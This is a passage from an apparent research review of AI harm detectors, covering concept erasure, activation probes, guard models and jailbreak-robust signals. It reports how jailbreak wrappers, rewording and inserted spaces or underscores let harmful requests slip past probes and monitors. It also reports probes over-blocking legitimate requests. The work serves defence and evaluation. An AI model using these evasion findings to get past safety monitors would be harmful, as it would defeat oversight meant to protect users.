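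Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, calculated the most information that can survive if no classifier of any kind can recover the attribute. Let X be the original activation, A the style and Z the erased activation. Perfect erasure means that I(Z; A) = 0, so Z reveals nothing about the style. In that case,

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information that Z keeps about the original activation. The right side is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the style is known. The result assumes that:

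- the eraser sees the activation but not the style label;
- there are finitely many possible activations, before and after erasure, and finitely many styles;
- no activation occurs in more than one style;
- there are more possible activations than styles.

If a model has four equally likely activations, two for prose and two for verse, the activation carries 2 bits of information, and 1 of those bits is the style. A perfect eraser can map one prose and one verse activation to an output z₁ and the other two to z₂, which keeps the remaining bit.

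An eraser that always gives the same output for the same activation can reach this limit only if every style has the same set of probabilities, as in this example, where both styles split 50/50. If prose split 50/50 and verse 90/10, such an eraser would have to remove other information along with the style. Chowdhury and colleagues propose a randomised eraser for cases like this. On simulated data, it erased the attribute perfectly but kept less information than the limit allows.

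The limit also counts all information equally, whether or not it helps detect harm. Suppose each style has one harmful activation and one harmless one. An eraser keeps 1 bit whether it pairs harmful prose with harmful verse or with harmless verse, but only the first pairing produces output that reveals anything about harm. If harm is more common in verse, no perfect eraser can pair every harmful activation with another harmful one, so some errors are unavoidable, as the bound by Zhao and Gordon implies.

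### Tests on toxic text

The closest test of erasing style from a harm detector is *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020), which used adversarial training to make a hate speech classifier ignore signs of African American English. False alarms on text in that dialect fell substantially, and the classifier's overall performance hardly changed. This suggests that even imperfect removal can help, although fewer false alarms don't prove that the classifier's representation no longer encodes the dialect.

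Chowdhury and colleagues also removed information about religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments, then trained a model to score each comment's toxicity. Compared with other erasure methods, theirs made the scores depend less on religion, with little loss of accuracy. But religion is part of a comment's content, so this shows only that a toxicity classifier can stay nearly as accurate after erasure, not that the method works for style.

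Both tests measured how a system treats different groups of texts. A more direct test for harm detection would rewrite each harmful and harmless request in different styles, erase style from the activations, and count how many verdicts still change with style and how many are wrong.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to split activations into two parts, one for the user's goal and one for its framing, instead of deleting one. Framing is how the user presents the goal, for example as research for a film script. It is broader than style, because a fictional scene adds content.

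To build training pairs, GPT-4.1 rewrote harmful and harmless prompts in two ways, keeping the framing but changing the goal, or the reverse. For example, "My novel needs a scene where a tenant opens a painted-shut window" has the same goal as a plain question about how to open the window, and the same framing as "My novel needs a scene where a tenant fixes a dripping tap." The final set had 6,269 prompts, which gave about 87,000 pairs with the same goal and 89,000 with the same framing.

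A small network then turned the activations of a frozen language model into a goal vector g and a framing vector f. Its main training loss was

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × (g·f)² + reconstruction loss

The contrastive loss moves goal vectors together when their prompts share a goal and apart when they don't, and it does the same for framing vectors. The middle term penalizes goal and framing vectors for pointing the same way. The reconstruction loss requires the two vectors together to preserve the original activations. Farzam and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and ideal training, each vector would contain all the information about its own factor, but the proof doesn't show that it would exclude information about the other.

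Their detector, FrameShield, compares a prompt's framing vector with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if the framing is unusual enough, so it relies on framing rather than ignoring it. The table compares its accuracy with that of JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations. One version of FrameShield uses the last layer, and the other uses whichever layer best separated 250 labelled prompts. The final column gives the second version's accuracy on goal categories missing from its reference set.

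| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer | Chosen layer, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 94% | 65% |
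| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 89% | 75% |

The FrameShield version with a chosen layer beat JBShield on all eight models, but the last-layer version did much worse on Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on new categories fell for five of the eight models, by 29 points for Qwen2.5 7B, although Farzam and colleagues expected FrameShield to handle new goals well because it relies on framing.

One reason may be that the framing vector also contains information about the goal. In Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and differences in goal explained 18%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for Mistral 7B, and in one of them goal explains slightly more of the variation than framing does. This leakage may even help the detector, because many of the harmless prompts combine a harmless goal with the framing of a harmful prompt, and a vector that held only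 framing could not distinguish them from the harmful prompts they were based on.

FrameShield may also block honest users who frame their requests unusually, such as a novelist researching a crime. Farzam and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not how often it blocks harmless requests. A harm classifier that used only the goal vector would come closer to ignoring style, but they didn't build one. Framing might still affect such a classifier, since it explained 18% of the variation in Llama 3 8B's goal vector.

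## Reading harm from a model's activations

Concept erasure removes style before a probe is used to detect harm. A developer could skip that step if the model already had an internal signal of harm that stayed the same in every style, because a probe could use only that signal. A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it does this, because it may be using a shortcut. For example, the probe that detected verse from Qwen3-14B's attention may have used length.

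### Building a mean-difference probe

The simplest harm probe needs only two averages. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built one for each of five open chat models:

1. Run 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests through the model and record the activations at one layer. Take the highest value that any token has at each place in the list, which gives one list z per request.
2. Average the lists for the harmful requests (μ₁) and for the harmless ones (μ₀). The probe's direction is v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.
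3. Score a new request as v·z, where a higher score means more harmful.
4. Try every layer, and keep the one that best separates another 100 harmful requests from another 100 harmless ones.
5. Set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of those second 100 harmful requests, so that about 95% of them exceed it.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 2) for harmful requests and (1, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request scores 4 and the average harmless one scores −1. A new request at (2, 1) scores 2, so a threshold of 1.8 would block it.

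The direction v reflects every average difference between the two sets of requests. If the harmful ones are blunter, or more often about hacking, v points partly towards bluntness or hacking. The threshold depends only on harmful requests, so step 5 does not limit false alarms.

### A signal that outlasts refusal

When an attack gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, the model may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Yin, Han and Li (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept those that got Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B to answer a request it refused in plain form, which left 378 prompts for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They then measured how much each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, contributed to the internal signal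 associated with refusal.

In the layers studied, 118 of Llama 3's attention heads responded differently to plain harmful requests than to harmless ones. Under successful attacks, 97 of those 118 responded about as strongly as before, or more strongly. The same was true of 62 of 82 such heads in Llama 2. The signal still weakened overall, with its average strength in the middle layers falling to 72% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama 3 and 56% in Llama 2.

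Their detector finds the places in a model where harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations, then combines the strongest of these into a score, without training any weights. They graded it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts. Across ten public benchmarks, it scored 0.09 to 0.38 higher than the models' own refusals for all seven models tested. With Llama 3 8B it scored 0.888, slightly above the best of four guard models (0.880). With the other six models it scored 0.752 to 0.860.

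So the activations contain information that the model's refusals don't reflect. That information might still be about the subjects and phrasings common in harmful requests.

### Probes that follow phrasing

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested that possibility on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were over 98% accurate on new texts from the datasets used in training, but caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unseen datasets of harmful requests. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was usually over 95% accurate on familiar datasets, so a classifier can score highly on them using little more than vocabulary.

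Three controls on a smaller group of models narrowed down what the probes had learned:

- GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each request and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless texts.
- GPT-4o then reworded the harmless texts from two of the datasets without changing their meaning. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.
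- On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes flagged 40% to 80%.

The second control is the most relevant to style because changing only the wording changed the probe's verdicts. Rewording might also get a harmful request past such a probe, but the control covered only harmless texts. Using an earlier layer or a different kind of classifier did not solve the problem.

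When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a text was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The probes therefore failed to use information that the models had. However, this test used ordinary requests, not the altered ones that had misled the probes.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes, one for each kind of harm, and saw average accuracy fall from 90% to 65% on new datasets. The words with the highest scores included "say", "top" and "stopped". Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts, so some of this may be noise.

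### Twins on the same topic

Schwarz's test uses pairs of requests that share a topic and have a similar form. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. In each pair, one request is harmful and the other is legitimate. For example, one asks for help deploying malware, and the other asks for help analysing it after an attack. For the painted-shut window, the harmless request might ask how to open the window in the user's own flat, and the harmful one how to open a neighbour's while she is away.

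The 450 pairs are in separate sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43. The table gives results for the set of 70, which Schwarz chose as the main test. The probes kept the direction, layer and threshold they had learned from ordinary requests. The last column averages the miss rate and the false block rate after Schwarz chose a new threshold using other pairs from the same set.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary requests | AUROC, twins | Harmful twins caught | Harmless twins blocked | Average error, new threshold |
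|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% | 23% |

At these thresholds, the probes mainly detect topic. With Llama, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 people with a legitimate reason to ask. On the other three sets, the probes caught 84% to 100% of harmful twins and blocked 47% to 100% of harmless ones.

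The probes picked up some of the difference between twins, scoring the harmful one higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a detector needs one threshold for all topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless twins score 0.9 and 0.8 in a pair about malware, and 0.6 and 0.5 in a pair about locks. The harmful twin scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful question about locks also blocks the harmless one about malware.

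XSTest, the usual test for over-blocking, would have missed all this, because the same probes blocked at most 1.2% of its harmless prompts. That is far fewer than Wang and colleagues' probes blocked. The two studies used different layers, training sets and thresholds, so a good result on XSTest may be weak evidence of how another probe will perform, or of how a probe will treat legitimate requests on dangerous topics.

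More flexible classifiers, trained on the same ordinary requests, made the opposite error. They blocked no more than 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on matched pairs largely solved the problem. Schwarz trained new classifiers for three of the models on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. Without further training, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations therefore already contained the distinction, but the first probes had learned the wrong direction.

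Classifiers that used only words or short runs of letters scored at least 0.976 on ordinary requests but at most 0.567 on the twins, so the original probes had learned more than vocabulary. But after training on matched pairs, a classifier using only word counts reached 0.955, and adding activations to text-only features brought no measurable gain. The pairs must therefore contain telltale wording, which makes the recovery less impressive. An automated judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels for single requests, but found the same form of request in only 72% of the pairs.

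There may be remedies other than matched pairs. Schwarz also fitted probes to about 3,000 varied requests in 43 categories, using methods that account for how activations vary together. With thresholds set on similar requests, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful twins in the main set and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other sets they caught as few as 56%. Schwarz changed several settings at once, so the higher catch rates may not be due to the varied data.

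### A change of surface form

Schwarz ran a separate test of surface form on Qwen 2.5 32B with 151 pairs of requests. Inserting spaces into the text lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.824 to 0.732, and inserting underscores lowered it to 0.721. When asked which request in a pair was harmful, the model was still right about 98% of the time. Among harmful requests that the probe had flagged and the model had judged correctly throughout, 37% fell below the probe's threshold after spaces were inserted and 33% after underscores were inserted.

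The comparison is uneven because the probe read only the first 64 tokens of each request, while the model processed the whole text. The insertions made every request longer than 64 tokens, so the harmful part may have been cut off, which could explain why the probe missed harm that the model seemed to recognise. Inserted spaces and underscores are also much cruder changes than verse or dialect, and a program can remove them before the probe runs.

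### What the text leaves out

Schwarz writes the correct label as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text, I is what the user intends, and C is the context, including who the user is, what they have permission to do and whom it affects. A probe sees only T. In the twins, the text itself shows which request is harmful, so missing information can't explain the probes' errors there. Real requests often lack such clues. A locksmith's question about a painted-shut window can be identical to a burglar's, just as a threat can be identical to a joke.

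A user can state an intention or claim permission, but the text alone can't prove either, since a burglar can claim to be a locksmith. Schwarz suggests checking authorisation outside the model, for example through a verified role or proof of ownership. The detector then has to combine that fact with the request.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found that probes and guard models are bad at a similar task, detecting whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Their mean-difference probe had almost the same AUROC whether the text included the correct rule (0.952), no rule (0.955) or a rule from another field (0.955), so it was detecting cases that sounded like violations. On datasets not used to build the probe, its average AUROC was 0.728, the same as for word counts.

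To make such cues useless, they crossed two rules with two cases in each of 200 templates. An invented example shows the design:

| Rule | Data deleted after 30 days | Data deleted after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Allowed | Violation |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Violation | Allowed |

Each rule and each case appears once with each label, so a detector has to combine the two. The original probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the best probe trained on these examples reached 0.67. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored at chance, as expected, because they check a fixed list of harms. Latent Policy Guard is a fairer test because it reads custom rules, and it scored 0.535. In another experiment, it cited the relevant clause at least 91% of the time, but replacing that clause with one that allowed the conduct changed only 7.1% of its verdicts.

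A general language model that had to answer in one token scored 0.507. The same model scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 templates when it could reason step by step. These cases concern regulation, so the result may not carry over to harmful requests. If it does, adding "this user is a verified locksmith" to a prompt won't help a probe much, and unclear cases should go to a slower model that can reason about the context.

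### Probes against the model's own refusals

A probe is useful as a safeguard if it catches harmful requests that the chat model would have answered. Any detector can catch more by flagging more, so a fair comparison holds the number of false alarms equal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compare probes with model refusals in this way for 15 open models. If a model refuses 24 of 536 harmless requests, they set the probe's threshold so that it also flags 24, then count how many harmful requests the probe flags.

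Their test also varies writing style. The 1,712 harmful requests take forms such as slang, dialect, technical language, persuasive arguments and jailbreak wrappers. The 536 harmless requests contain violent-sounding words or use the same kind of wrapper. The table gives the median share of harmful requests caught. Latent Guard is a published monitor that compares a request's activations with the harmful and harmless averages at every layer. The text embeddings come from a separate small model.

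| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Small neural probe, at the end of the request | 36% |
| Word counts | 24% |
| Text embeddings, linear classifier | 33% |
| Text embeddings, small neural network | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

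Probes that read activations at the end of the request did about as well as classifiers that did not use the chat model's activations. Their one clear advantage was on requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear text classifier's, but this required 2,000 training examples of each class.

Latent Guard did much better just before the reply, where the activations also reflect what the model is about to do. To find out which signal it was reading, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model, A, refused and another, B, answered, or the reverse. Let π(A) be the probability that A's monitor scores a request that A refused above one that A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. Then

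Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both monitors ranked the requests identically, any advantage for A would be an equal disadvantage for B (for example, scores of 0.7 and 0.3), and Π would be 0. A positive value means each monitor follows its own model's decisions. On a separate set of 1,048 requests, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. A direct measure of the model's tendency to refuse scored 0.45.

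The same pattern held across all 38 combinations of probe, training set and position. On the restyled requests, every combination that clearly beat the refusals had a Π of at least 0.25. Such a monitor can detect when a model almost refused, but it misses harmful requests that the model also misses. For three models that Mishra and colleagues examined, between 366 and 568 of the 750 requests with persuasive arguments got an answer and also passed Llama Guard 3 and both versions of Latent Guard.

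The 32% figure probably understates how well the refusals did, because they were identified by a search for set phrases. Of 135 replies to harmful requests that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Better labels would make the probes at the end of the request look worse compared with the refusals.

These results also suggest that the signal Yin and colleagues found may partly reflect a tendency to refuse that was too weak to stop the model from answering, since they traced it from a direction associated with refusal. Mishra and colleagues did not test Yin and colleagues' detector.

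### Training pairs that weaken the shortcuts

Taken together, these experiments show that a harm probe can follow topic, wording or the model's own plans instead of harm. Erasing style from the activations would leave the topic shortcut in place. Training pairs can target each shortcut separately:

| What the pair keeps the same | What it changes | Labels | Shortcut it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
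| Topic and style | The action requested | Different | Topic |
| Content | Style | Same | Style |
| Sentence pattern, wrapper or alarming word | The aim of the request | Different | Phrasing |
| The request | Verified permission | Different if permission matters | Ignoring context |

Pairs of the first kind are not enough if the harmful twin is usually blunter, because the probe can learn bluntness instead of harm. Each twin therefore needs a version in every style, as with restyled training data. With three styles, the two questions about windows become six examples. The word "neighbour" would still predict the label, so other pairs need harmless requests about neighbours.

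If a probe's data covers only one kind of harmless request, its false alarms can shift to other kinds. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on data that included many harmless requests with alarming words. With thresholds set on such requests, the linear probe's detection rate for harmful requests was 47 percentage points higher than the models' refusal rate. But the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the models refused only 4% of them.

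HaloGuard's developers combined matched topics with shared wrappers, but for a guard model rather than a probe. None of these probe studies trained on every topic in every style. A developer who tries this should test the probe on new topics as well as new styles, and count how many harmless twins it blocks at its working threshold. It also helps to train a classifier that uses only word counts on the same pairs. If it does as well as the probe, the wording of the pairs still shows which twin is harmful.
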